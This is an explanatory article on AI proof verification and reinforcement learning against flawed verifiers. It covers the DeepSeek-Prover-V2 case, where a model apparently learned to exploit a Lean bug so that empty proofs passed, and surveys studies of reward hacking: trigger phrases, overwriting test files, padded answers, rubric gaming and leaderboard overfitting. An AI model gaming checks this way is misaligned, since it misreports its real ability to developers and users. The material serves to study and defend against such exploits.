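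People rarely write a proof from top to bottom, so Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished steps. Lean treats the step as done and warns that the theorem uses "sorry". The tactic "apply?" searches the library for results that might help and lists suggestions. If none completes the step, it inserts "sorry" so that the user can carry on without an error message.

Mathematicians were unlikely to run into trouble with this. They use "apply?" to get ideas, then replace it with one of the suggestions. They also tend to build on the theorems they prove, and a theorem missing from the environment causes an error as soon as another proof refers to it. Small front-end faults come up regularly on the Lean forum, but a mathematician who meets one wants a real proof, so they work around the fault or report it, and have no reason to write more proofs that rely on it.

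### DeepSeek's prover

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lean's verdicts shaped their training at two stages. In the first, the model repeatedly attempted problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved, and the developers trained the next version on the proofs Lean accepted. The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

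The large model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard competition for undergraduates.

The small model unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had not, bringing their combined total to 62. It did so in its fast mode, which writes a proof without first reasoning in words. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 in this mode, while the large model, nearly 100 times its size, solved 16. Ren and colleagues reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and thought this technique helped it with problems about finite sets.

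The paper's appendix printed two of these proofs. Within a day of the announcement, a reader named Wang Jingting pointed out on the Lean forum that both used "apply?" and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. The exchange is in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread opened by Jiang (2025). Several people reran the proofs and argued for a day about why Lean had not reported a problem.

### Two errors that hid each other

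Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that the answer involves universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets. A proof may not introduce a level that the theorem's statement does not allow for, but the cardinal functions introduced one.

Either mistake alone would have been visible. An unfinished "apply?" normally leads to the warning about "sorry", and a stray level leads to an error message. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the two together produced neither:

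1. "apply?" failed to complete the step and inserted a special form of "sorry" that the front end reserves for places where it has already reported an error. In this case it had not reported one.
2. The front end then detected the stray level and prepared an error message, which happened to contain the special "sorry". Lean suppresses such messages, on the assumption that they only repeat a problem the user has already seen.
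3. The error still stopped Lean from going further. It never reached the stage at which it would have sent the proof to the kernel, added the theorem to the environment and warned about "sorry".

The user saw a proof with no complaints, and Lean had no record of the theorem. The usual checks gave these results:

| Check | What it looks at | Result in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Code editor | Messages from the front end | No errors or warnings about the gap |
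| Build command | The same messages, for a whole project | Success |
| lean4checker | Theorems in the environment, sent through the kernel again | No errors, because the theorem was not there |
| Listing the theorem's axioms | One named theorem | Error: no such theorem |
| Student autograder | The theorem that the instructor asked for | Rejected: not found |

DeepSeek's own check seems to have worked like the first two. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version, said that its check relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. The verifier in DeepSeek's training therefore included the kernel, the front end, and DeepSeek's rule that a proof was correct if Lean reported no problems, and the blind spot came from combining them.

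Rob Lewis wrote the autograder to mark students' homework. A person reading the paper had already found the fault, but the day after the first report, Lewis and Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, showed that the autograder rejected an example of it, while lean4checker, a tool made for rechecking proofs, had let one through. An empty file also causes no error messages, so a program that marks homework has to confirm that the required theorem is present, a check that DeepSeek's pipeline lacked.

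Morrison called the fault a user-interface bug. It did not make Lean's logic unsound, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison thought anyone running an AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem exists. Jason Rute, another participant, replied that people would not use good checks unless Lean made them easy. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), he called lean4checker the gold standard in general but noted that it alone would have missed this fault.

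Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the fault by moving the check on levels to a later point, which let the warning about "sorry" appear again, although Zhu knew of no earlier report of the problem. He then found a related fault in current versions, and Lean's developers fixed it within days, for release in version 4.20.0.

### What happened to the scores

The forum at first identified three wrong solutions: the two in the appendix and one among the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released. It was reasonable then to fear worse. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, relaying a suggestion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense".

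That claim turned out to be far too strong. Volunteers checked all 439 released miniF2F solutions and found only one that relied on the fault. The problem it solved was in the validation set, which DeepSeek had used in training, so the headline score of 88.9% on the test set did not change. The validation score fell from 222 to 221 out of 244 problems.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares each proof with the theorem it was supposed to prove. All 49 passed. He also read the proofs alongside the original problems and found that two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much easier than intended. After he corrected these, the score fell to 47 of 657, still a record by a wide margin. Later work such as *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses this figure. The "apply?" fault did not contribute to the reduction.

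Participants in Jiang's thread reported that DeepSeek revised the paper that summer and acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The combined total of 62, which included the small model's 13 extra problems, therefore no longer stands, though the thread does not give the exact number of wrong proofs.

According to the same reports, the revision described the behaviour as absent from the large model's output. One forum user doubted this because a table of the large model's results counted the faulty miniF2F proof. But Ren and colleagues explain that most of the validation results in that table came from an earlier stage, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the steps of proofs that another model had outlined. The faulty proof falls in a category where the large model added nothing, so the smaller prover probably wrote it. If so, the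 proof may also have gone into the training data, since at that stage DeepSeek trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.

### Whether training spread the exploit

The case that training favoured the exploit is circumstantial, because people on the forum had no training records to examine, but it is still fairly good. Xin had seen no "apply?" in proofs by the previous model, which DeepSeek had tested in the same environment. The blind spot therefore existed before the exploit appeared in the proofs.

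The pairing itself is the better evidence. Zhu at first thought "apply?" appeared next to a stray level by coincidence, but withdrew this once he understood the mechanism. A proof that used only "apply?" would have produced a warning and earned no reward. Adding a cardinal function, which the mathematics did not need, made the warning disappear. If a model tries many combinations at random and training keeps those that pass, one would expect this odd pair to survive.

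Rute asked why the trick had not taken over, since it could "prove" any theorem. Another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough. The choice of training problems may also have mattered. In the first stage, the model kept returning to problems that honest attempts had failed to solve, where a shortcut helps most. But for reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues chose only problems that the model could already solve some of the time, which reduced the shortcut's advantage.

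GasStationManager, the pseudonymous forum user who built SafeVerify, argues in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that a model will exploit any flawed proof checker if it explores enough. The user points out that current training rewards models for breaking the checker, and that nobody is notified when one succeeds. In an earlier reply to Rute, the user wrote that a model uses such an exploit "because as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

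The remark does not depend on the model having beliefs. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the main information about whether a proof was correct, and it was 1 for both real and empty proofs, so it could not have taught the model the difference. The model might have learned the difference elsewhere, for example from human-written text explaining that "apply?" only makes suggestions. Rute thought that the model's written reasoning, if anyone could see it, might show the model treating the step as legitimate. The small model probably wrote no reasoning for its PutnamBench proofs, because it produced them in the mode that skips reasoning.

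GasStationManager suggested adding false theorems to the training problems as canaries, or adding both a theorem and its negation. If the model "proves" a false theorem, the checker must be faulty. Rute noted that a model might not attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager also warned that developers who discard every model caught this way may end up selecting for models that avoid the traps.

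Another suggestion was to have a second language model read the proofs. GasStationManager tried this in May 2025 with two leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both flagged the "apply?" line in the faulty miniF2F proof, but both also rejected a valid proof because they could not follow a long chain of tactics in it. Used as a filter, they would have stopped the exploit but also discarded some valid proofs.

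### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's reference manual now has a chapter on deciding whether to believe a proof. It distinguishes honest proofs, written by people who are trying to produce something valid but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The malicious category "includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs". There is no exception for models whose developers mean well, so DeepSeek's proofs would have belonged in this category before anyone noticed a problem. This is sensible advice about how much checking to do, although "malicious" is a strange word for a proof that was selected only because it passed the checker.

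The manual then describes four checks, each meant to be used on top of the ones before:

- **Check marks in the editor.** Two blue ticks beside a theorem indicate that the kernel has accepted a proof of it. The manual considers this enough for everyday work.
- **Listing the axioms.** A proof can rest on earlier theorems that are unfinished. Lean records each "sorry" as an extra axiom, so a list of everything the proof assumes will reveal it. Only three standard axioms should appear.
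- **Running lean4checker.** This sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some bugs in the way Lean keeps its records, and code that added theorems without checking them.
- **Running comparator.** This is now the gold standard, for proofs that may come from a serious attacker.

The DeepSeek fault shows why it matters to use the checks together. Listing the axioms would have exposed it, but lean4checker, one step higher, would not. Listing the axioms can also miss a fault. While investigating, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem containing a "sorry", although the front end did show an error in that case.

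The page for Lean's *Comparator* describes the last check. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in a trusted file, the challenge. Comparator compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox, which should keep it from affecting the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and could otherwise alter the challenge or the checker. Comparator then exports the result as plain data and checks that the solution proves the same statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through the kernel and, optionally, through nanoda, a separately written kernel. A proof with the "apply?" fault would fail because the solution would not contain the theorem.

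The organisation that develops Lean built comparator with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions, who needed a trustworthy way to judge proofs by language models. Rute had asked for something similar. Comparator's manual suggests reserving it for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes. Training is arguably also a high-risk use, since it can involve checking thousands of proofs per round and updating the model on every verdict. GasStationManager recommended using the safest available check during training, even though it would be slower. Rute preferred a fast check during training, with a stricter one run occasionally and on all published results.

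Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended problem. The model's proofs of the two faulty PutnamBench statements would have passed, since they were valid proofs of those statements. The revised DeepSeek paper describes another case, in which the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from a different benchmark. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid but useless as a solution.

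Comparator's developers warn of a similar gap when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge asks whether a famous conjecture is true and leaves a blank for the answer. A solver can fill the blank with the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. The developers say someone must always check such answers separately.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

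The DeepSeek fault did not involve the kernel, but in 2026 people working with AI found errors in the kernel itself. Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix a soundness bug, one that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator keeps that code out of the kernel's process, so the bug did not affect it.

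The next release fixed another soundness bug, which a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had exposed. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. According to *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*, a post on the site 0dev, the kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated data types, and Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug after an AI-assisted attempt on the conjecture. Another account credits a different researcher, who used the false disproof to publicise his company, which would make it a stunt from the start.

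These errors were deeper than DeepSeek's, since everything else in Lean relies on the kernel. They probably distorted model training less, because the people who found them recognised that the results were false, and Lean's developers learned of each bug and fixed it. In DeepSeek's case, training rewarded the model for exploiting the error, and DeepSeek's developers initially took this for mathematical skill. It may not always be so clear whether a bug was found by people or exploited in training. OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and outsiders do not know whether its staff went looking for all of them or whether some turned up as reward hacking in training.

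Comparator's optional second kernel offers some protection against bugs of this kind, unless both kernels share a misunderstanding of the same complicated rule.

### A wager on the next failure

Later in 2026, a formal-methods researcher who also works in computer security bet $256 that a flawed AI proof would get past both comparator and human experts. A programmer who writes and reviews extensions to Lean took the other side. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean users examine it on the forum, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

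They both think that Lean has more soundness bugs and that AI systems will find and use them. They disagree about how long the result would fool people who know Lean well.

The researcher expects commercial demand to put great pressure on Lean, because AI companies want tasks with automatic verifiers for reinforcement learning, and theorem proving may be the best there is. The researcher also thinks that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that these models are improving quickly. After working in security, the researcher doubts that any system is safe. For example, some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about the software takes into account.

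The programmer replies that exploits tend to be brittle. Lean lets users inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that works against one tool usually looks wrong in another. For example, if someone writes the data type behind the false Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, it causes an error before it reaches the kernel. The exported file that comparator checks is only data, so experts can study it without running hostile code. Code that tampers with Lean also has to use a limited set of distinctive commands, which reviewers know to look for. The programmer worries more about an exploit buried in an enormous proof, and admits having thought less about wrong statements.

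The evidence so far partly supports each side. Readers found the "apply?" proofs within a day, and reviewers of the false Collatz disproof, including a language model, could see that it was a cheat. But both tricks were easy to spot once someone read the text, and the "apply?" proofs would not have passed comparator.

The faulty PutnamBench statements are a better precedent for the researcher. The model's proofs of them were valid, and about a month passed between DeepSeek's announcement and Tsoukalas's report that the statements were wrong. He was working through 49 proofs more or less alone, and nobody had claimed a famous result. A disputed proof of a famous result would get attention much faster. But he found the errors by comparing the formal statements with the original problems, which neither comparator nor a second kernel can do.

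## Training language models against verifiers with known flaws

Outsiders didn't have DeepSeek's training records, so they could only infer that reinforcement learning had spread the "apply?" exploit. In 2026, several research groups ran smaller experiments where they knew the verifier's flaw and had a better way to judge the answers. Training sometimes multiplied the verifier's errors, sometimes left them in proportion, and sometimes nearly removed them.

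### One training update

RLVR repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. In GRPO, the size and direction of the push on answer $i$ depend on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

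$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a push of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one.

If all eight answers get the same verdict, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a push on one answer also changes its answers to other prompts. Both facts matter when the verifier makes mistakes.

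### Why random errors mostly cancel out

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. GRPO compares answers with each other, so what matters is the gap of 0.7. In general, if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho_1$, the gap is

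$$1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

As in Rad and colleagues' model, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly, as long as the gap is positive. A wrong answer may pass by luck, but the next one like it will probably fail, and the wrong answers that pass have nothing in common that training could reinforce.

Models can learn even when surprisingly many of their rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 4.8% of a set of math problems. Training with correct rewards raised this to 75.9%, and training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still raised it to 72.0%. With the rewards reversed on 50% of questions, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts, because the gap is then zero.

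The formula does not capture some limits of this tolerance. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the gap was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 5 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, but note that real verifiers can violate it, for example when certain phrases make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. A model can learn to use such phrases to get wrong answers accepted.

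Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of known verifier flaws by training a model on arithmetic problems, in work that Gupta and Joshi summarise. With a correct verifier, the trained model got 85.6% right. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model got 0.6% right. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third flaw, which worked only half the time.

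The loss of accuracy depended on how much better answers scored with the trigger than without it, multiplied by how often the model used the trigger at the start. The selection formula uses the same two quantities. A trigger that works only half the time gives little advantage to a model whose honest answers usually pass.

### Inheriting errors and amplifying them

Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 50% are rejected. If training only removes the rejected answers, 80% of the model's answers will be correct and 20% will be wrong. Wrongly accepted answers have doubled as a share of all its answers, but they are still one in five of those accepted. Researchers say that the trained model has inherited the errors. If wrong answers rise above one in five of those accepted, training has amplified the errors.

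There is a theoretical reason to expect inheritance. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of an answer $y$ becomes proportional to

$$(\text{original probability of } y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer has the same reward, so all of them grow by the same factor and their proportions stay fixed. But real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no penalty, and need not end up at this optimum.

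In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model on 64 single-digit multiplications. The model had about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to list the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while the verifier's error rate stayed constant.

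| | Wrong share of accepted answers | Correct share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, same wrong answer for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

This happens because all the problems train the same parameters. If all 64 problems accept "01", each reward for it makes the model more likely to write "01" on the other problems too. If only one problem accepts it, the model becomes less likely to write "01" each time it tries that answer on one of the other 63. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training a separate copy of the model on each problem, so that nothing learned on one could affect another. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

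The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely. Half ended below the original 12.8%, and one reached 56%. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When the rate was three times higher, the share of the common wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points on average, while wrong answers accepted on only one problem still declined. At the two highest rates, wrong answers of both kinds grew. At every learning rate where training worked at all, the outcome was worse when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on more problems, but this did not always determine whether the error grew or shrank.

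A tiny model learning multiplication differs greatly from a commercial language model, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. They suggest that their result may explain why studies of larger models disagree. In a preregistered experiment, with its plan fixed in advance, Zhang trained models with weak and improved test suites for short programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other tests almost unchanged, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 updates. Each of those test suites had its own gaps, so a program that wrongly passed one would probably fail the others.

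Khalifa and colleagues instead let models overwrite the file containing the tests, a trick that works on every task. Six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began cheating within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but nobody has measured how widely the larger models' errors were shared.

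### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Amplification can happen while a model is still improving. If the model goes from producing mostly rejected answers to mostly accepted ones, the number of correct answers may rise even as wrong answers make up a larger share of those accepted. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when the loss outweighs the gain, assuming the verifier accepts every correct answer.

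Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Correct answers then make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. Writing $\dot{p}$ and $\dot{q}$ for the rates at which $p$ and $q$ are changing, correctness falls when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because wrong answers make up a growing share of accepted answers. The right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 62% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 15%. The gain is about 1.8 percentage points and the loss about 3, so correctness falls from 54% to just under 53%, but the developers see only the rise in acceptance.

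Moya and colleagues identify two forces behind the growth of $q$. Wrong acceptances contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The other force comes from the model's parameters. A change that helps the model write correct answers instead of rejected ones may help it even more to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or may do the opposite.

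In the simulations, the outcome depended heavily on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with acceptance. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

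The set-up made this result more likely, because the hint gave the model a shortcut and its earlier training had included examples of it. Correct answers earned the same reward, but copying a hint was probably much easier to do reliably than applying the rules. The same thing happened in the test-suite example, where honest attempts often failed.

Helff and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also describe, found a similar problem with a less contrived verifier. The models had to find a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples, such as which features put an object in a group. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with it learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The verifier's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 updates.

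### Seven flawed verifiers compared with an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of verifier flaw on one task. The task used lists of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model had to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it, and it lost marks for omitting any of them or citing others. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can calculate exactly which ones determined any decision.

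The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter model whose explanations scored 0.731 out of 1 and trained it for 150 updates with each verifier. An exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores affected training only in the comparison runs that used them as the reward.

| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end | True score on 96 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
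| Missing one rule | 0.62 and 0.46 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Treats some features as interchangeable | 0.96 and 0.98 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% chance | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Same, 15% chance | 0.52 and 0.35 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Same, 30% chance | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Does not penalise extra features | 1.00 | 0.692 |
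| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where two figures appear, they come from two training runs. The verifiers' own scores come from explanations written during training, so the two columns differ even for the exact verifier.

Neither of the last two verifiers penalizes an explanation for citing too many features. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when only three mattered, and both verifiers gave the explanation a nearly perfect score.

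The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage, even though it couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The model almost always got the decision right, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

The verifier with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones, but training with it worked about as well as training with the exact verifier. The flawed verifier still usually ranked a better explanation above a worse one, and GRPO uses only the comparison between them.

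Random misreading lowered the final score about as much as the worst blind spot did, which complicates the claim that training tolerates noise. A verifier with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features will misread at least one in about 80% of explanations. The developers would have had a warning, though, because the score from the noisy verifier was also poor.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This error rate was 21% for the verifier that checked only whether the cited features settled the decision. They found that the damage was roughly proportional to the error rate multiplied by the fraction of updates that taught the model anything. At the same error rate, verifiers that scored too generously did more than twice as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A generous verifier can train the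 model toward bad answers, whereas a harsh one mostly just fails to reward good ones.

In ten further runs with different software, the same blind spot lowered the true score every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Five preregistered attempts to explain the difference failed. One model hardly exploited the blind spot until it had more preliminary training, which suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit a flaw.

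### Weak and strong verifiers of medical and scientific answers

Answers to medical and scientific questions often have no single correct form, so developers may score them with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A language model acts as the verifier and checks which items the answer contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two such verifiers and judged the results with a panel of three leading language models that were not used in training.

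On ordinary answers written before training, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical judgements and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each.

The researchers then measured how often the whole panel disagreed on rubric items that the training verifier marked as newly satisfied by the model.

| | Weak verifier, start of training | Weak verifier, end of training | Strong verifier, throughout |
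|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, most of the model's apparent progress was false by the end of training. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end, and the share of false progress did not trend upward.

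Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak verifier made them about seven times as often. They passed answers that met only part of an item, assumed that something had been said when it had not, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Some of these mistakes may therefore be common to language models, including the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of verifier and subject, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat of the experiment.

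Using a stronger verifier did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right.

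### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A verifier's accuracy still helps predict the outcome of training, but can't predict it alone. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. The results with the two rubric verifiers are consistent with this. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, the same error rate led to very different results, and when they varied both the error rate and the sharing of wrong answers, sharing explained more of the difference than the error rate did. Gupta and Joshi also report that one verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

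Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta for AI agents that use phone apps, has a verifier with unusually high measured accuracy. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (*Gaia2*, 2026) designed it for training as well as testing. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a solution written by a person. On 450 runs labelled by people, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model judging the runs on its own agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

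Even so, as with the test suite and the shortcut, a sample of 450 could easily miss a rare kind of wrong run that training would then make common. The designers evidently did not rely on the accuracy figure alone, since they added checks against hacking to the verifier's text comparison.

Developers also can't detect a verifier's mistakes from the training records alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the verifier gives the same verdicts, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training runs the same way in both and leaves identical records, so no program that reads only those records can tell the cases apart. The proof doesn't cover a developer who reads the answers and knows something about the subject, because that knowledge adds information the verifier never had.

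### Repairs that worked

Adding outside information can work very well in practice. Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted answers in the digit task and flagged the wrong ones. Training then made those answers less likely, with each update adjusted to avoid slowing the overall rise in acceptance. The model got 97.2% right when every accepted answer was checked, instead of 2.2%, and 95.2% when only a quarter were. So few checks were probably enough because the errors in this task all followed one pattern.

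Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfect verifier on one update in ten was enough to free models that had stopped improving. Occasional use was less effective against the triggers planted by Egashira and colleagues, who needed a perfect verifier on every second update to prevent a complete collapse. Even then, the model continued to produce the trigger.

Developers can also fix the verifier's flaws, and the results depend on which flaws they fix first. Li and colleagues used a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each multiplication problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to each. They then tried two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing the unique ones led to 90.9%. With the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's scores were high after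 both repairs, so they would not have shown developers that one repair was much better.

Helff and colleagues closed the loophole in their verifier by requiring the rule to work on another task with the same logical structure, which a list of labels cannot do. This kept the verifier's score close to the true score throughout training.

A common repair for a language model used as a judge is to train it on answers that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of experiments in which some models had collapsed into giving mostly empty answers, which the judge accepted. Retraining the judge prevented all eight collapses and cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42. However, a new search still found short strings that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

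Two other common methods have narrower uses. Cai and colleagues correct for random errors by replacing the verifier's reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

In the example with error rates of 20% and 10%, an accepted answer earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29, so correct answers earn exactly 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction, which needs only the rate of wrong rejections, gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed when the errors in the answer key followed the model's own mistakes. Neither correction has been tested against a blind spot that the model could learn to exploit.

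The other method is the penalty for moving away from the original model. It can prevent amplification, but it also preserves errors that training would otherwise have removed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, when each multiplication problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The evidence for all these repairs is limited. Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

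## Repeated submissions to a public leaderboard

In reinforcement learning, a program uses each verdict to change the model. On a public leaderboard, developers do this themselves. They submit a model, look at its score on a fixed set of test questions, keep the changes that raised the score and build the next model on them. They can reuse the same questions for years. Some of the gains may then come from luck on those questions and would not carry over to new ones. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

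In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proved that someone could climb a leaderboard by submitting random guesses. Studies of real competitions have since found surprisingly little adaptive overfitting, but it is less clear that language model benchmarks are as safe.

### Climbing with random guesses

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives competitors a set of test examples but withholds the correct answers, or labels. Competitors can repeatedly submit predicted labels. Kaggle scores each submission on part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It uses the rest for a final ranking after the competition closes.

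Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose every label is either 0 or 1. The attacker then takes three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the scored labels right.
3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

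In the example, the test set has 12,000 labels and the public score uses 4,000 of them. A random list gets about half of those right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The lists kept in step 2 average 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong about any scored label. One such list is almost useless by itself, but a vote among hundreds of them combines their small advantages. A short calculation gives the expected scores.

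| Random lists submitted | Public score of the majority vote | Score on the other 8,000 labels |
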